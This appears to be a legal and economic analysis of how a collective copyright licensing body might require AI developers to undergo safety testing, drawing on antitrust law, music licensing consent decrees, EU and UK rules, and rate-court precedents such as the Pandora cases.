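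In the autumn, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption of their own so that they could slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies wanted to keep out smaller rivals. Strict licence conditions could attract the same suspicion. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

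Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks companies need a waiver less than the debate suggests. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already offers several ways to work together on safety.

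Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably stops regulators from weighing safety against lost competition. Another pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors. The survey is small and anonymous, and the Chamber is a business lobby, but these objections apply equally to publishers.

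An exemption for developers would not cover rightsholders. It might still help them if developers used it to agree on a testing standard that a licensing body could then adopt.

Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a private suit, filed in September, that accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. If publishers delayed a model through a joint licence, the developer's customers might try a similar claim against the publishers.

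### Choices that lower the risk

Non-exclusive mandates are the most important protection. Members should be free to license their works directly, at any price and without the safety condition. The body will lose some business to members that undercut it, but it can tell a court that the developer, like CBS, had a real choice.

The body should also take its safety condition from an outside standard, such as the testing rules in the EU's code of practice. Publishers that write their own standard can more easily add terms that protect their sales, and a developer's lawyers will look for those terms in the minutes of their meetings. For the same reason, the body should keep safety conditions separate from any limits on outputs that compete with members' works.

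Individual opt-in brings the scheme closest to the universities' plan, but it weakens the licensing body's bargaining position. Suppose the invented developer estimates that it has a 4% chance each year of losing a $1.5 billion copyright case. Legal protection is then worth $60 million a year to it. Clean files are worth another $20 million, so the whole corpus is worth $80 million a year. Suppose also that each work accounts for an equal share of the value and the fee.

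| Share of the corpus with the condition | Developer's gain if it tests and licenses everything | Gain if it licenses only the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $15 million | None |
| 60% | $15 million | $12 million |
| 50% | $15 million | $15 million |
| 40% | $15 million | $18 million |

If the condition covers 60% of the corpus, the developer still does better by testing, but at 40% it does better by skipping the tests and going without those works. The owners of more than half the corpus therefore have to choose the condition, and the licensing body must not coordinate that choice.

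A mandate that takes effect only when publishers of 80% of a field have signed is a reasonable way to found a licensing body. Using such a threshold for the safety condition is dangerous under competition law, because each publisher would be agreeing to refuse developers only if its competitors did too. In 2000, a federal appeals court relied on that kind of evidence against Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers to limit their sales to discount warehouse clubs. Each toy maker was willing to do so only if its rivals did. A body should ask members about the safety condition separately and in confidence, and shouldn't tell them how others have answered before they decide.

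A more cautious body could leave the condition out of its licence and only collect information. In 2006, the U.S. Department of Justice reviewed a shared database in which clothing companies could record conditions in factories. A data licensing body could keep a similar register of developers' test certificates and incident reports, and each publisher could consult it before deciding whether to license. This would put much less pressure on developers, but publishers would know which ones had been tested.

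Finally, the body should ask for clearance before it signs its first developer. In the United States it can request a business review letter, as the universities did, or an advisory opinion from the FTC. It can also ask the European Commission for informal guidance. The request should describe how members opt in, who wrote the standard, what share of the field the body covers and what testing is likely to cost.

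A favorable business review letter does not rule out a lawsuit. In *Justice Department Will Not Challenge Worker Rights Consortium's Designated Suppliers Program*, the U.S. Department of Justice reserves the right to sue if the plan it cleared turns out to harm competition, and private plaintiffs can still sue. An administration that has backed developers on fair use may also be slow to approve a plan that restrains them. But if the department refuses, as it did in 2008, the founders can redesign the scheme before any developer has a claim for triple damages.

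## Reconcile conditions with a duty to license everyone

A safety condition that complies with competition law can still fail, because large licensing bodies often have a duty to license anyone who asks. Governments impose this duty because a body that represents most composers can ruin a radio station by refusing it a licence. Founders who want to refuse unsafe developers need to know where the duty applies and what exceptions it allows.

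### The American consent decrees

By the late 1930s, ASCAP controlled most of the popular music on American radio. Broadcasters founded BMI as a rival, and after ASCAP demanded much higher fees, broadcasters kept its songs off the air for most of 1941. The Justice Department sued ASCAP that February. The department's *Response to Public Comments on the Joint Motion* dates the resulting consent decree to 4 March 1941 and describes a substantial amendment in 1950. The first version banned exclusive rights and discrimination between similar customers. The 1950 version added the duty to license everyone and let a court set the fee if the parties could not agree. BMI also accepted a decree in 1941, and its present one settled a 1964 government suit.

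ASCAP's current decree, the Southern District of New York's 2001 *Second Amended Final Judgment*, orders it to license its whole repertory "to any music user making a written request". The only exception is a user that has not paid fees it indisputably owes. ASCAP therefore could not refuse a user for breaking the law or skipping a safety test.

The decree also forbids ASCAP to discriminate in fees or other terms between "similarly situated" licensees, meaning music users in the same industry that "operate similar businesses and use music in similar ways and with similar frequency". It lists other relevant factors, such as whether the users compete and where their revenue comes from. The list is open-ended, so a lawyer could argue that a safety record counts, but every listed factor concerns music use, money or the cost of running the licence. Under the same wording, two chatbot makers that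 used a corpus in the same way would probably be similarly situated even if only one tested its models. Licence terms must also avoid "unreasonable burdens or costs", and the invented developer would object to a $15 million condition on a $50 million licence.

BMI's decree, the Southern District of New York's *Final Judgment*, is slightly looser because it allows different terms where "applicable business factors" justify them. A licensing body under similar wording could argue that a developer with poor security is a worse business risk, but it would struggle to argue the same about a developer that hasn't tested its model for weapons knowledge.

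Finally, ASCAP may hold only "rights of public performance on a non-exclusive basis", so its members can always license their songs directly. The Department of Justice took ASCAP back to court for signing contracts that made it some members' exclusive licensor. ASCAP paid $1.75 million to settle and agreed to stop music publishers from overseeing its licensing, according to Courthouse News. The same clause prevents ASCAP from selling a training licence, because training involves copying songs, not performing them. BMI's decree has no such limit.

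Both decrees remain in force. The department reviewed them twice in the past decade. It proposed no changes in 2016, and its antitrust chief, Delrahim (2021), closed the second review without changes in *Statement of the Department of Justice*. Only the court can end the decrees, according to Next TV's *DOJ*. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) still treated them as binding in a letter to Congress, and there has been no public sign of a change since.

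The decrees bind only ASCAP and BMI, so a new body that licensed training data in the United States would start without a duty to license everyone, but it might later acquire one. In its letter, the Copyright Office cites its earlier concern that regulating some music bodies and not others creates "opportunities for regulatory arbitrage", and businesses that buy music licences told the Office that the decrees' protections don't apply to newer bodies. If a data body became large enough to make its safety condition effective, developers would have good reason to ask the government for a similar decree. A representative of the music company Concord complained that, under the existing decrees, ASCAP and BMI "lack the ability to say 'no'", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony, Warner Chappell, Concord, Reservoir urge less regulation of PROs*.

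### Publishers that tried to leave for some customers only

Around 2010, several large music publishers decided that ASCAP was getting too little from internet services such as the radio company Pandora. They wanted to negotiate with those services themselves while ASCAP kept collecting from everyone else. EMI threatened to leave completely unless ASCAP allowed this, so ASCAP changed its rules. EMI withdrew its "new media" rights in May 2011, and Sony and Universal followed in 2013. All three signed direct licences with Pandora. But Pandora had already asked ASCAP for a licence covering 2011 to 2015, and it argued in court that this licence still had to include the three publishers' songs.

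The Southern District of New York (2013) agreed with Pandora, and the Second Circuit upheld the ruling in *Pandora Media, Inc. v. American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* (2015). ASCAP had to offer its whole repertory to every eligible user, so a publisher could not contribute songs for some users and withhold them from others. The judges described membership as a "take-it-or-leave-it" offer and added that publishers outside ASCAP could refuse any user.

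The publishers had withdrawn the same rights from BMI, with an even worse result. In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Pandora Media, Inc.* (S.D.N.Y. 2013), Judge Louis Stanton held that copyright law allowed the withdrawals but that BMI could no longer license the affected songs to anyone, including ordinary radio stations. BMI argued that its decree didn't stop it from agreeing not to serve particular customers. Stanton thought this "puts matters backwards" and that a body with BMI's market power could not hold songs that came with "an invitation to a boycott attached".

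Members who wanted to withhold their works from unsafe developers would be asking for the same thing. Suppose a body has ten customers the size of the invented developer. A publisher with 5% of the corpus earns $2.5 million a year from each, $25 million in total, and wants to cut off one developer that skips its tests. Under the ASCAP ruling, the developer would keep the publisher's works for as long as the publisher stayed in the body. Under the BMI ruling, all ten customers would lose them. The publisher would risk $25 million a year to deny one developer 5% of the corpus, and would have to negotiate direct deals with the other nine to recover their share of that income. A large publisher might manage that, but the novelist who earns $2.78 a year from each developer could not.

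Letting each member decide separately whether to attach the safety condition lowers the risk of an illegal boycott, but a decree like ASCAP's would forbid this arrangement because some customers would get fewer works than others. Stanton did accept that BMI could leave out dramatic performances, such as stage musicals, because it had never licensed them to anybody. By the same reasoning, a data body under a decree could stop licensing training altogether and leave its members to sell training rights directly, on any conditions they liked, though they would lose the bargaining power of a shared corpus.

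### Songs that a campaign may not play

Licences for political campaigns come closest to a conduct exclusion under the decrees. A concert hall's ordinary BMI licence does not cover a campaign rally, so the campaign needs its own. BMI's *Music Licensing for Political Entities or Organizations* describes a campaign licence that covers over 25 million works but lets BMI remove a work if its songwriter or publisher objects to the campaign's use of it. BMI introduced this licence around 2010, according to Internet and Technology Law, which also quotes a BMI representative as saying that playing a song after notice of its removal is a "material breach". ASCAP's campaign licence also lets members exclude songs, as the R Street Institute's *Can Artists Legally Stop Trump from Using Their Music?* notes.

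Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Court Enjoins Use of Song at Campaign Events in Hayes v. Trump* quotes the licence that Donald Trump's campaign signed in November 2022. Under its terms, works "may be excluded from this license if notice is received by BMI" that a songwriter objects to the campaign's intended use. The songwriter does not have to show that the campaign has done anything wrong.

In June 2024, BMI told the campaign that it had removed "Hold On, I'm Comin'" after an objection on behalf of David Porter, who wrote the song with Isaac Hayes. The campaign kept playing it, and Hayes's estate and family company sued. In September 2024 a federal judge in Georgia ordered the campaign to stop. He found that its performances after the notice were probably unlicensed, and that association with the campaign could harm the owners in ways that money would not repair. He did not order the campaign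 to take down videos of past events.

The clause was therefore effective against a customer that ignored it, but the court did not decide whether it is compatible with BMI's decree. Trump's lawyers later dropped the argument that the campaign had a valid BMI licence, according to *Donald Trump and Isaac Hayes estate reach settlement in copyright case* (Music Business Worldwide). The heirs ended the suit in February 2026 on terms that bar them from refiling it (*Isaac Hayes Heirs Drop Suit Against Trump Over 'Hold On' Use*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). No court appears to have ruled in any other case on whether such a clause is compatible with the decree.

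Legal scholars have raised the issue, though. Condit (2018) argues that the Justice Department should amend the decrees because "all or nothing" licensing has weakened songwriters' control. Scholnick (2022), in *Licensed to Rock the Campaign Trail*, asks directly whether the campaign licences violate the decrees. The Pandora rulings suggest that they might, since a song removed from one campaign's licence stays available to its opponent. The bodies' best defence is that both decrees let them restrict a song when doing so reasonably protects the value of its performance rights, and a songwriter can plausibly argue that fans will turn against a song they associate with a politician they hate.

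A safety condition would be much harder to defend this way. Although a developer that leaks the corpus reduces the value of the books in it, one that skips a test for weapons knowledge probably doesn't, and few readers would know that it had trained on a particular novel.

Removing works one by one would also put little pressure on a developer, even if it satisfied the objectors' consciences. A campaign that loses its closing song has to find another before the next rally, but a developer licenses so many works that it would hardly notice losing a few. If the owners of 1,000 of the 8 million publications in the earlier hypothetical example objected, the developer would lose works that account for $6,250 of its $50 million fee.

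A body outside the decrees can use a simpler rule. SESAC, one such American music body, excludes all political campaign events from its general licence, so it doesn't have to judge which campaigns deserve the music.

### The European directive

EU law gives licensing bodies more freedom to refuse a licence. Article 16 of the 2014 directive on collective rights management requires these bodies and their customers to negotiate in good faith and give each other the information they need. Licence terms must rest on objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Once the body has the information, it must promptly offer a licence or explain why it does not intend to license that service. The directive therefore allows for some refusals, though it doesn't list acceptable reasons.

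A body could satisfy the duty to explain by writing that a developer lacks a named certificate. It would have more trouble if it wrote that the developer seemed careless, because the developer could not tell what to change and a court could not check whether the body had treated a rival the same way. Even an objective criterion can be discriminatory if it excludes some developers without good reason. A developer would argue that safety testing has nothing to do with how it uses books. The body could answer that Article 16 doesn't limit its criteria to copying, but the EU's highest court has not settled the point.

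If a customer offers a new type of online service that has been public in the EU for less than three years, a licensing body need not give other online services the same terms. The body could therefore try a safety condition with one willing start-up, as STIM did with its attribution rules. General-purpose chatbots have been available for about four years, so it would be hard to call them a new type of service.

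The directive also lets rightsholders choose which rights and types of works to give a body. A publisher can let the body license photocopying but keep the right to license training for itself. But nothing in the directive entitles a member to choose the body's customers one by one.

Good faith is a particular problem for AI licences because some of the uses they cover may not need permission. In *Licensing works for AI*, Viveca Still, a legal adviser at Finland's finance ministry, considers it clear that developers need permission to include protected works in AI output but not for uses within a copyright exception. Nordic bodies nevertheless extend their licences to such uses. Still asks whether this complies with the directive and stresses that bodies must license responsibly.

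By contrast, the Nordic music bodies hold that developing or selling any AI model requires a licence, according to a position paper from STIM. This leaves little room for the mining exception, although the paper accepts that the exception may cover some text and data mining. Five of the bodies adopted joint principles for AI licensing in June 2025, according to Koda's *Nordic music organisations* (2025).

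A safety condition would worsen any dispute over whether developers need a license for works whose owners have not opted out. If developers are free to mine those works, a body that requires $15 million of testing before it will "license" them is restricting a use it has no right to control. The body should limit the condition to works with a valid opt-out and say so in the offer.

Some European scholars want to go further and require by law that all AI licensing go through collective bodies. Wolters Kluwer points out that a body could still refuse a licence under such mandatory collective management. This could help a safety scheme, since no publisher could undercut the body by licensing directly. But it would also give the body a legal monopoly, and legislatures tend to impose a duty to license on such monopolies.

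### What a dominant body may ask of its members

EU competition law places extra limits on a body with a dominant position. In *BRT v. SABAM* (1974), two songwriters had signed over all their present and future works to the music body SABAM, then gave a Belgian broadcaster the rights to a song. The Court of Justice held that a dominant body abuses its position if it imposes obligations on members that it doesn't strictly need for its purpose and that unfairly restrict their freedom over their own works. The Court also recognised that a body needs enough rights to bargain with powerful customers like broadcasters.

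This case concerned members, not customers, but it matters for a body that takes exclusive rights and then refuses to license any developer without a safety certificate. An author who wanted to license work to an uncertified developer could argue that the body exists to collect fees and can do that without a say in AI testing. The body could reply that the condition would be worthless if members could license uncertified developers themselves. That reply works only if AI safety is part of the body's purpose, which the author disputes. Non-exclusive mandates avoid this dispute because they leave members free to license any developer directly.

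### Germany's duty to contract

Germany goes further than the directive. Section 34 of its Collecting Societies Act requires a body to license its rights to anyone who asks, on reasonable, objective and non-discriminatory terms. GEMA, which won its case against OpenAI over song lyrics in Munich, is under this duty. If the ruling stands, OpenAI will need GEMA's permission to use those lyrics, but GEMA will have to grant it on reasonable terms.

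The Federal Court of Justice has held that, despite this duty, a body may refuse a licence if it is not abusing its monopoly and has overriding legitimate interests. A court then weighs both sides' interests in light of the purpose of the law.

A dispute between the visual arts body VG Bild-Kunst and the foundation behind the German Digital Library shows what kind of condition might be compatible with a duty to license everyone. The library wanted to display small pictures of artworks on its website. VG Bild-Kunst would license them only if the library took technical steps to stop other websites from embedding the pictures. The foundation sued, arguing that the duty to contract entitled it to a licence without this term. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that embedding a picture by circumventing such protections requires the rightsholder's permission. This helped VG Bild-Kunst because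 its condition protected the same rights it was licensing.

A condition that a developer must secure its copy of the corpus closely resembles VG Bild-Kunst's term, but a condition requiring independent testing for dangerous capabilities does not, because it protects the public rather than the works. A German court might still accept public safety as a legitimate interest, but the licensing body would have to explain why it should pursue that interest when regulators already do.

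German law also lets customers who dispute the fee start using the works if they pay the amount they accept and either deposit the rest or pay it under protest. This rule applies only to disputes over the amount, so a developer that rejected a safety condition could not use it to begin training. It would have to challenge the condition first, and the delay could be long enough to give the body some bargaining power.

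### Britain's Copyright Tribunal

British law has no general duty to license everyone, but a developer can often ask the Copyright Tribunal to overrule a licensing body. The route depends on how the body licenses. Many bodies run a licensing scheme, which sets out when they will grant a licence and on what terms. A developer that meets the scheme's terms but is refused can apply to the Tribunal for a licence. A developer that the scheme excludes has to show that the refusal is unreasonable.

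The Tribunal decides what is reasonable in the circumstances. It looks at the licences available to others in similar circumstances and must prevent unreasonable discrimination between a body's licensees. It also considers any other relevant factor, so it could hear evidence about the risk a safety condition addresses. Most of its cases have been about money, and none appears to concern a condition like this.

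If a body licenses outside a scheme, a developer can ask the Tribunal to review proposed terms, but not an outright refusal. CLA may be such a body, because it tailors its training licence to each customer. It would then have an incentive to refuse a licence rather than offer one with a safety condition. If CLA offered the invented developer a licence for $50 million plus the testing condition, the Tribunal could strike out the condition and leave the fee, saving the developer $15 million a year. If CLA made no offer, the Tribunal would have nothing to review. But Britain has kept its version of Article 16, so CLA would still have to give reasons for refusing, and a dominant body that refused without good reasons could face a competition claim.

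### Two wordings compared

A collective licensing body can defend its refusals more easily if it licenses every developer who holds a particular certificate, provided the certificate is open to all and issued by someone else. It can then justify each decision by pointing to that document. A body that licenses "developers we consider responsible" may want to exclude the same careless company, but it can change its mind about anyone, and a rejected developer will suspect that it has favoured a better-paying rival.

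| Where | "Developers we consider responsible" | "Developers holding certificate X, open to all" |
|---|---|---|
| United States, under a decree like ASCAP's | Fails | Fails, because unpaid fees are the only ground for refusal |
| United States, without a decree | No duty to license, but discretion looks bad in a boycott case | No duty to license, and easier to defend in a boycott case |
| EU directive | Probably fails as neither objective nor checkable | Probably survives if the body gives reasons and the requirement is proportionate |
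| Germany | Fails | Likely to survive for security of the corpus, doubtful for testing of models |
| United Kingdom, under a scheme | Probably fails as unreasonable discrimination | Could survive, but the Tribunal may change it |

Requiring a certificate is compatible with a duty to license everyone only if developers can get one. If there are only two assessors and they have a year-long waiting list, licences are in practice open only to the developers who booked first. The licensing body should publish the criteria, accept certificates from any qualified assessor and offer a provisional licence to developers that have applied and are waiting. It should also match the tests to what a model can do, since a small developer could fairly say that a uniform test discriminated against it.

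A licensing body that wanted more certainty could ask for a change in the law. Under British law, the Tribunal already must not treat a refusal as unreasonable if granting the licence would have broken conditions set by the promoter of an event, such as a concert or football match. Parliament could write a similar rule for a recognised safety certificate. The rule would only need to let a licensing body insist on testing, not require it of every developer.

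## Set the fee and defend it before a rate court

A developer that dislikes a licensing body's terms may be able to go to a rate court instead of accepting them or going without the corpus. A rate court is a court or tribunal that sets the licence fee when the two sides cannot agree. A new American body would have no rate court unless a decree or statute created one, but a developer in Britain can often turn to the Copyright Tribunal. These disputes take years, and in some the user can keep using the works throughout.

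### From application to appeal

BMI's decree sets out a typical procedure, according to the Second Circuit's *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. North American Concert Promoters Association* (2026). A music user applies in writing, and BMI has 90 days to name a fee that it considers reasonable. If the two sides can't agree, either can ask the federal court in Manhattan to set the fee. While it waits for a fee, the user may perform any song in BMI's collection, and it pays nothing unless the two sides agree on an interim fee or the court sets one.

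At trial, BMI has to prove that its proposed fee is reasonable. If it fails, the judge sets a fee based on all the evidence. The judge tries to determine fair market value, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on at arm's length. Blanket licences have no competitive market where that price can be observed directly, so the judge looks at comparable deals. A deal counts for more if its parties, rights and economic circumstances resemble those in the dispute, and if its market was reasonably competitive. The final fee applies from the date of the application, and either side can appeal.

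Under these rules, a body cannot pressure a developer by refusing a licence, because the developer already has permission. Interim use would also be worth more to a developer than to a concert promoter. A promoter needs permission again for every show, but a developer could copy the whole corpus in the first month and finish training before the trial began. The court could back-date the fee, but it could not require safety tests for a period that had already passed. If the dispute lasted five years, the invented developer would save $75 million by not testing.

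The developer might also gain from the delay. The Second Circuit held that a trial judge may refuse BMI interest on the gap between the interim fee and the final one. Suppose the developer pays $30 million a year for five years before a court sets the fee at $50 million a year. It then owes another $100 million, but if the judge refuses interest, it has gained about $10 million by paying late, at 5% simple interest.

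Under British law, by contrast, a licensing scheme that users challenge stays in force until the Tribunal decides, so a safety condition in it would presumably stay in force too. Founders who have to accept a rate court should ask for the same rule. If they can't get it, they should ask the court to include the terms on corpus security and incident reporting in any interim licence.

### Why Pandora got two different rates

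Pandora fought ASCAP and BMI over its fees at almost the same time, with different results. ASCAP asked the Southern District of New York for 1.85% of Pandora's revenue for 2011 and 2012, 2.5% for 2013, and 3% for 2014 and 2015 (*In re Petition of Pandora Media, Inc.*, 2014). Pandora offered 1.7% throughout, the rate for ordinary radio stations. Judge Denise Cote set 1.85% for all five years. BMI asked the same court for 2.5% for 2013 to 2016, and Pandora argued for 1.7% to 1.85% (*Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Pandora Media, Inc.*, 2015). Judge Stanton set 2.5%.

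The judges disagreed mainly about Pandora's direct licences with large publishers. Its 2013 deals with Sony and Universal implied rates of 2.28% and 3.42% for ASCAP's share of the music. Cote refused to treat these deals as evidence of fair market value. Sony had withdrawn its digital rights from ASCAP and would not let ASCAP give Pandora a list of the songs affected. With a few business days left in 2012, Pandora could shut down, infringe Sony's copyrights or accept Sony's terms. Cote held that a price agreed under such compulsion was not a market price. She also found "troubling coordination" between the two publishers and ASCAP.

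Stanton had evidence from after the parties in ASCAP's case had finished gathering theirs. In December 2013, Pandora signed new deals that implied rates of up to 5.85% for BMI's share. The price had gone up even though Pandora had had a year to work out which songs it would need to remove. Its executives had also discussed the new deals by email without mentioning any fear of infringing copyright. Stanton concluded that Pandora had paid more because it wanted the songs.

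An AI developer that signs a licence after being sued could argue, as Pandora did, that it had no real choice. Cote's ruling would support that argument if the licensor had withheld information the developer needed to avoid infringement. A licensing body should therefore give developers a full list of its members' works, even though the list makes it easier to train without those works.

### The concert promoters' case

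The most important recent American decision concerns live music. BMI's licence with an association of concert promoters, most of them controlled by Live Nation and AEG, had cost about 0.21% of ticket sales. For 2018 to 2022, BMI asked for 0.8% of a wider range of revenue that included ticket sales, some service fees, VIP packages and sponsorship. The association offered between 0.21% and 0.275% of ticket sales. Judge Stanton set the rate at 0.5% and accepted most of the wider range, but excluded sponsorship.

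The Second Circuit overturned both parts of that decision in February 2026. It held that the judge had given too much weight to licences from two smaller bodies that are not under a decree, and that he should not have relied on licences with promoters outside the association. Those promoters had recently agreed to pay the same bodies higher rates than the association had, which suggested that they had less bargaining power. A simple average of the deals the court considered comparable, or possibly comparable, came to 0.38%. Giving the BMI and ASCAP deals double weight lowered the average to 0.33%.

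BMI (2026) noted that the ruling sends the case back to Stanton to explain more fully what rate is reasonable, and still lets him consider free-market deals. BMI also petitioned the Supreme Court, where the North American Concert Promoters Association (2026) waived its right to respond in August. Vasant (2026) reported in *Broadcast Music, SiriusXM to face off at US antitrust trial* that another dispute over BMI's rates, with the satellite radio company SiriusXM, goes to trial in January 2027.

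Times in the table run from the date one side asked the court to set a fee. Law360's *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. North American Concert Promoters Association* gives the date for the promoters' case, and the Second Circuit's *Pandora Media v. American Society of Composers, Authors & Publishers* (2015) gives the date of ASCAP's appeal ruling.

| Case | Body asked | User offered | Court set | Time to first decision | Time to appeal ruling |
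|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCAP and Pandora | 1.85%, rising to 3% | 1.7% | 1.85%, upheld | 16 months | 30 months |
| BMI and Pandora | 2.5% | 1.7% to 1.85% | 2.5% | 23 months | None |
| BMI and concert promoters | 0.8% of wider revenue | 0.21% to 0.275% of ticket sales | 0.5% of wider revenue, overturned | 54 months | 89 months |

The British Tribunal is not much faster. The media-monitoring company Meltwater challenged the Newspaper Licensing Agency's licence for online news in late 2009, and the Tribunal ruled in February 2012. It accepted the licence in principle but lowered the fees.

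A large developer might train several generations of models in the time that any of these cases took.

### Comparison deals for AI training

A rate court pricing an AI licence in 2026 would have plenty of deals but few good comparisons. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), a list the copyright owners' group updated in October 2026, is a reasonable place to start. The table shows some of the best-known deals, with their reported prices, and one settlement that a rightsholder would probably cite.

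| Deal | Reported price | Main problem as a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | Over $250 million across five years | One publisher, and the deal also covers news in chatbot answers |
| Reddit and Google | $60 million a year | Volunteers' posts, not edited text |
| Axel Springer and OpenAI | "Tens of millions" | Too vague to convert into a rate |
| HarperCollins book licence | $5,000 a title | Selected books from one publisher |
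| Yahoo and the Internet Licensing Collective | Undisclosed share of revenue | Concerns AI answers, not training |
| Authors' settlement with Anthropic | $1.5 billion | Settled claims over pirated copies and licensed nothing for the future |

A licensing body can't set its fee by multiplying these prices by the number of titles. At $5,000 a title, a corpus of 8 million publications would cost $40 billion, eight times the hypothetical developer's yearly revenue.

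In the promoters' case, BMI's economist scaled each deal by how much concerts used each body's songs. If a promoter would pay ASCAP $5 for a concert that used twice as many BMI songs, it should be willing to pay BMI $10. This method works badly for training because nobody records how much each work contributes. Suppose a publisher with 5% of the corpus earns $5 million a year from a developer the size of the invented one. Scaling by the number of works would value the whole corpus at $100 million a year, or 2% of the developer's revenue. If the publisher's articles supply 10% of what the model gains from the corpus, that value falls to $50 million, or 1%. Even in music, where records exist, the promoters' economist found that changing one small body's estimated market share by four percentage points doubled the implied rate for BMI.

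Most of the contracts are also confidential, and even when the price is known, it may not be clear what the developer bought. Smith notes that early announcements described the licensed uses in general terms, such as helping to develop AI models.

Secrecy matters less once a case begins, because a court can order the parties to produce their contracts. Cote read some terms that are blacked out in her published opinion. Stanton printed a long chain of Pandora's internal emails, in which executives discussed paying Universal the equivalent of 4.25% for its BMI songs. Pandora later told him that no more than 1.85% was reasonable. A developer's private view of what a corpus is worth could become public in the same way.

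The body has to set its fee before a case begins, when it has little information. Collecting the prices of its members' direct deals would be risky, because Cote counted the leak of Sony's confidential terms to Universal as part of the coordination that made their deals unreliable. An independent economist could instead read the contracts and recommend a fee without telling any publisher what its rivals earn.

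A rate court will probably give the first few licences a lot of weight. The Second Circuit treats earlier agreements between the same parties as the starting point, partly because economic theory offers no single correct price for a blanket licence. Mather's model-based estimate of 15% to 35% of revenue would therefore probably not persuade a judge. BMI had let Pandora renew a standard 1.75% licence every year since 2005, and Pandora used that rate against it in court. BMI showed that the rate was out of date, but only after a five-week trial. A body that wants to attract its first customers with a low introductory fee should state in the contract that the fee is introductory and when it ends.

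### What a rate court would do with a safety condition

No rate court appears to have ruled on a term about a user's safety practices, though rate courts do rule on terms other than the percentage. In the BMI case, Stanton chose a four-year licence over the five years that Pandora wanted. He also approved a minimum fee of 10% of the full price, which Pandora would owe even if it licensed all the music directly. For radio stations that stream under an American statutory licence, the terms in the Federal Register cover payment, accounts, confidential information and audits, all of which concern money or the records needed to check it.

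The Second Circuit's ruling on the promoters makes a safety condition harder to keep. The court held that a judge needs a "compelling reason" to impose a substantive term that none of the comparison deals contains. It applied this rule to the wider pool of revenue, which no domestic concert licence had ever used and which would have been expensive to calculate. It reasoned that a buyer and a seller both want terms that maximise the deal's total value, and then bargain over the price, so neither would choose a term that harms one side more than it benefits the other.

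A condition that costs the developer $15 million and gives authors nothing fails that test. Only the two parties' gains count, even though the public might gain a great deal. Since none of the published AI licences requires safety testing, a judge who followed the ruling would probably strike out the condition and set a fee for the corpus alone.

The body could argue that its members do value the condition. Suppose the fee without it would be $50 million and members would give up $20 million a year to have the models tested. They would then accept any fee above $30 million with the condition, and the developer would pay up to $35 million. A fee of $33 million would leave both sides better off, so a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree to the condition. The judge would then have to put a price on safety, and the body should expect the fee to fall as a result. It would need good evidence,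 such as a binding vote by members to accept the lower fee. A survey in which members said they cared about AI safety would be much weaker.

Signed licences would help more, because the condition would no longer be unprecedented if several large developers had already accepted it. But those developers would have to be similar to the one in court. A start-up's consent would prove little about a company with $5 billion of revenue, just as the independent promoters' licences proved little about the association. A token deal with a friendly developer would not help much either. Stanton gave no weight to one of Pandora's direct licences, partly because lawyers had negotiated it with a view to using it as evidence. Every licence the body signs without the condition would also weaken its case.

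### A two-tier fee

A body that expects the court to reject its condition could instead offer a lower fee to developers that meet it. Suppose it charges 1.25% of revenue normally and 1% to developers that test their models. The invented developer would owe $62.5 million without testing or $50 million with it. Testing costs $15 million, more than the $12.5 million discount, so the developer would save $2.5 million by skipping the tests and paying the higher fee. The discount would have to be at least 0.3 percentage points to cover this developer's testing costs. At 0.25 points, it would cover them only for a developer with revenue of $6 billion or more.

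A discount is easier to defend than a refusal because every developer still gets a licence, as a duty to license everyone requires. It can also influence a developer during a long dispute, because the final fee is backdated to the application and a developer that tested its models while waiting could claim the discount for those years. But the developer would have to guess whether the court would approve the discount. If it thought the chance was 50%, the discount would need to be 0.6 points to make testing worthwhile.

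The body would still have to prove that the higher rate was reasonable. If the comparison deals suggested a rate of 1%, a judge could treat the extra 0.3 percentage points as a fine for not testing and reduce it. The table shows how the developer would respond to different orders.

| Rates set by the court | Cost if the developer tests | Cost if it does not | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3%, or 1% with tests | $65 million | $65 million | Either |
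| 1.25%, or 1% with tests | $65 million | $62.5 million | Skips the tests |
| 1.1%, or 1% with tests | $65 million | $55 million | Skips the tests |
| 1%, or 0.65% with tests | $47.5 million | $50 million | Tests |

A judge could therefore make the safety condition ineffective by lowering the higher rate, without discussing safety. The last row avoids this because the standard rate matches the comparison deals and the discount is taken from that rate. But the members would then receive $32.5 million a year from a developer that tests, instead of $50 million.

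The promoters' case offers some support for discounts. Their association received 10% off for handling administrative work, and Stanton refused to let BMI remove the discount because the association had already done the work. A discount for securing the corpus has a similar justification, because security lowers the risk of a leak that would harm the members. Weapons testing saves the body nothing, so to justify a discount for it, the body would need evidence that its members value the tests.

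The body should base any discount on costs it can verify. Pandora wanted to deduct the cost of its own advertising staff from the revenue on which it paid fees. Stanton let it deduct only commissions paid to outside agencies, up to a limit, because BMI could not control what Pandora counted as an internal cost. A safety discount could likewise depend on an outside assessor's certificate and invoice rather than on the developer's estimate of its internal costs.

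The main weakness of a discount is that a rich developer can pay the full fee and ignore the conditions. Testing may cost it far more than the assessor's bill. If the tests delayed a release and lost the invented developer $40 million in sales, the total cost of complying would be $55 million. The discount would have to be 1.1 percentage points to cover that, so at a standard rate of 1%, even a free licence would not be enough. The developers with the most valuable releases would be the most likely to pay the higher fee, and their models may also be the ones that most need testing. A body could reduce this problem by requiring every licensee to secure the corpus and using the discount only for testing.

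## Detect evasion

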